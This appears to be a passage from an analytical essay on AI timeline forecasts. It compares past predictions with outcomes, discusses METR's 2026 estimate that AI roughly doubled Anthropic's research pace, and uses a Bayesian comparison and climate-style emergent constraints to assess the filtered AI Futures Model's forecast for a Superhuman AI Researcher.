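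| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
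| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd says that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

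This does not show that company leaders are the best forecasters of AGI. They have reasons to be optimistic whatever the evidence, and a person who always expects fast progress will score well in any period when progress speeds up. Todd traces many of his own errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. His two clear misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, are therefore closer to one mistake than to two. The epidemic models made the same kind of mistake when deaths were rising.

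Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like one from 10% to 12%.

Some of the slow forecasts were right. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This prediction depends less on benchmark trends than the others do, so it is probably more useful as a separate test.

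### Revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

Readers can also judge a model by its revisions if its authors update it every few months. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

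Halstead, whose forecast first appeared in August, gave January 2029.

The shorter doubling times, Kokotajlo's lower threshold and a new version of METR's test all contributed to the April revision. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In August the forecasters added uplift and revenue to their ways of setting the threshold, and the dates moved only a little.

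If a forecast reflects everything its author knows, nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Forecasters whose dates move earlier every time are probably reacting too slowly to new evidence. Both columns move earlier at each step, but two revisions would go the same way half the time by chance. Kokotajlo's dates had also moved later during 2025, from 2027 to 2028 and then to 2029. The record up to August is too short to show a bias.

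### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

An estimate by METR then led the forecasters to their November revision. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

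The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the score rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes one way of analysing the benchmarks, and other reasonable assumptions, such as different estimates of question difficulty, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

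The ratio was only 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current excess over the old pace, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Interviews suggest how AI might help. One researcher said that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and run, so with AI's help he now tries more of them. Others hand ten ideas at once to AI agents. Outsiders can check the 1.9 against a published curve, as 新智元 notes, but because of the redactions they have to rely on METR's judgement for AI's share.

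Other explanations fit the public data too. If Anthropic's released models were the only evidence, Mowshowitz writes, someone could argue that progress jumped once with the Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with several trend lines and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. nostalgebraist suggests that reinforcement learning reached Anthropic late, which would explain much of the curve without any help from AI agents.

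METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Training is only one use of a company's chips, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which

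software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computation^0.45

If Anthropic increased experimental computation in proportion to the speedup in labour, the exponents imply that labour produced 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, and Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below half. AI could reasonably be credited with the extra computation too, since it made that computation worth buying. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because a company can't keep doubling its supply of chips as easily as it can copy software.

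If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) sets out the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Labour is only about half of what goes into better algorithms, so it would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, which brings her estimate to roughly tenfold today. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold, a match she calls surprisingly good, though earlier staff estimates were probably too high. Her figure would fall if Tadepalli is right about experimental computation.

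### A 4% event

The AI Futures Project combined METR's two numbers, a pace 1.9 times the old one and an 80% share of the increase due to AI. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. A reconstruction of *AI 2027* doesn't reach that speedup until about April 2027. Reality was therefore five months ahead of the scenario on this measure but had trailed it on most others, a difference that a single overall pace can hide.

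Lifland and colleagues then checked what their own model had predicted less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, it had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. Others were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks METR's own team hadn't expected a large acceleration either.

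How much an event like this should count against a model depends on what other models said. Suppose a rival had given it 30%, and someone had thought the two models equally likely to be right. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability that the model gave to the event:

(0.5 × 0.04) : (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.02 : 0.15

The result is about 12% for the AI Futures Model and 88% for the rival. This calculation treats the speedup as certain, but METR's figures are far from certain. A reader can account for that uncertainty by averaging the results for the cases where the speedup did and didn't reach 1.7, weighting each by its probability.

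| Probability that the speedup is at least 1.7 | AI Futures Model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 88% |
| 80% | 21% | 79% |
| 50% | 35% | 65% |

Even at 50%, the evidence favours the rival by nearly two to one.

The 30% is invented, which is a weakness of many such comparisons, because anyone building a model after the event can make it give the event a high probability. The comparison needs a rival forecast made before the event, and there were some candidates. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that several AI company researchers expected automated research sooner than they did, but gave those opinions only a little weight. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Both forecasts came from people with access to the redacted evidence or an interest in the answer, so their success may reflect better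 information rather than a better model.

### Keeping the futures that match

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only their model's simulated futures that matched a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026, without changing the equations or parameter ranges. In those futures, the median date for reaching a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of simulated futures would have reached 1.7 by then.

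They compared this with several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup of research for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
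| Davidson's toy model of a takeoff driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

All the rows except the last point to 2027, but most of them use data from Anthropic, and the correlation formula applies to methods as well as predictions. If reinforcement learning or extra chips explain more of Anthropic's pace than METR thinks, most of the dates in the table will be too early for the same reason.

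The forecasters all settled on 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This was a large change for Lifland, who in August had given only a 10% chance of the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, by June 2027. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

### Emergent constraints

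Climate scientists have long experience of using a present-day measurement to narrow a set of simulated futures. They call the method an emergent constraint. The researchers take several dozen climate models and plot something measurable today, x, against a quantity that nobody can measure yet, y, such as the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the models fall near a line,

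y = a + b·x

the researchers put the real value of x into the equation and read off y.

One constraint that has lasted well concerns the warming effect of melting snow, which exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. In 2006 Alex Hall and Xin Qu showed that climate models in which this effect is strong every spring also have a strong effect over a century of warming. Satellites can measure the spring effect. The relationship makes physical sense because the same process operates on both timescales, and it held when Qu and Hall tested it on the next generation of models.

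Many other constraints have held up less well. In 2018 Peter Cox and two colleagues used year-to-year variation in global temperature to estimate the warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 2.8°C, with a likely range of 2.2 to 3.4°C, much narrower than the usual range. Two years later a team led by Manuel Schlund tested 11 published constraints on the same quantity, including this one, against the newest climate models. Most of the relationships were weaker in these models than in the ones researchers had used to find them. When there are enough measurable quantities to choose from, some will correlate with future warming by chance in any set of 30 models.

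The filter on the AI Futures Model uses the same method as a climate constraint, but it is riskier in one respect. A climate constraint draws on models from many research centres, though even those share ancestors. Every future in the AI Futures Model comes from the same equations, so the link between today's speedup and the date of the milestone is built into the model. Varying the parameters can't show whether another model would give the same link. A useful test would be to apply the same 1.7 to Kwa's eight-parameter model and Davidson's full takeoff model, and see whether the dates agree.

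On the other hand, there is a good reason to take the filter seriously. AI research speeding itself up is the central mechanism of every takeoff model, as melting snow is in Hall and Qu's constraint, so the speedup isn't a quantity that someone found by searching for correlations.

### Filter or rebuild?

Filtering is the right response if the equations are sound and only the parameters were uncertain. In that case, the 4% was an unlikely draw, and the surviving futures describe where the world is. If the equations leave out a mechanism, filtering will keep whichever parameter values best compensate for the omission, and these may be wrong in ways that affect the forecast.

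A made-up case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model has AI speed up research only through better research taste, and that this contribution doubles every four months and must reach 10 for the milestone. If all of today's 0.7 comes from taste, the milestone is 3.8 doublings, or 15 months, away. But suppose 0.5 of it is a one-time gain from automating routine coding, which the model leaves out. Taste then contributes only 0.2, and the milestone is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months, away. The filter can't separate the two cases, because both give 1.7 today.

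Two things suggest that something like this happened. First, in the typical future that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is one reason the filtered date is so early. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's November tests, in which AI models often built on their first attempt and missed the important findings, though Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. Second, when Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the futures chosen for November alone typically had a larger speedup by then. Matching one measurement by getting the earlier months wrong is a reason to doubt the filter.

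Besides applying the filter, the forecasters looked for reasons why their model had failed. They considered both different parameter values and changes to the equations, and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations concerns AI coding just short of the Automated Coder level, when engineers may already have stopped holding up research even though a company couldn't yet do without them. They also infer that each extra point on the capability index has recently raised AI's effect on research by a larger factor than before, so a model with a fixed link between the two would have underestimated that effect.

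METR's estimate is weak evidence, for or against, about the stages after the Superhuman AI Researcher. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) responds to the project's forecast for the automation of all white-collar work by pointing out that METR measured the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from excellent AI researchers to AI that excels at everything else. They expect that step to need data from other fields that takes time to collect. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out and thinks people have updated on them too quickly. The filter has the same limitation, since it discards futures based on today's speedup and so leaves the model's assumptions about later stages almost untested.

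Some of this will be testable soon. Half of the filtered futures reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027, so if AI companies still prefer their human researchers in summer 2027, the filter will have given a misleading date. METR could also repeat its measurement at Anthropic or make it at a second company. A speedup that grew from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months should be well above 2 by spring if research taste is driving it, and should level off if it came from a one-time gain.
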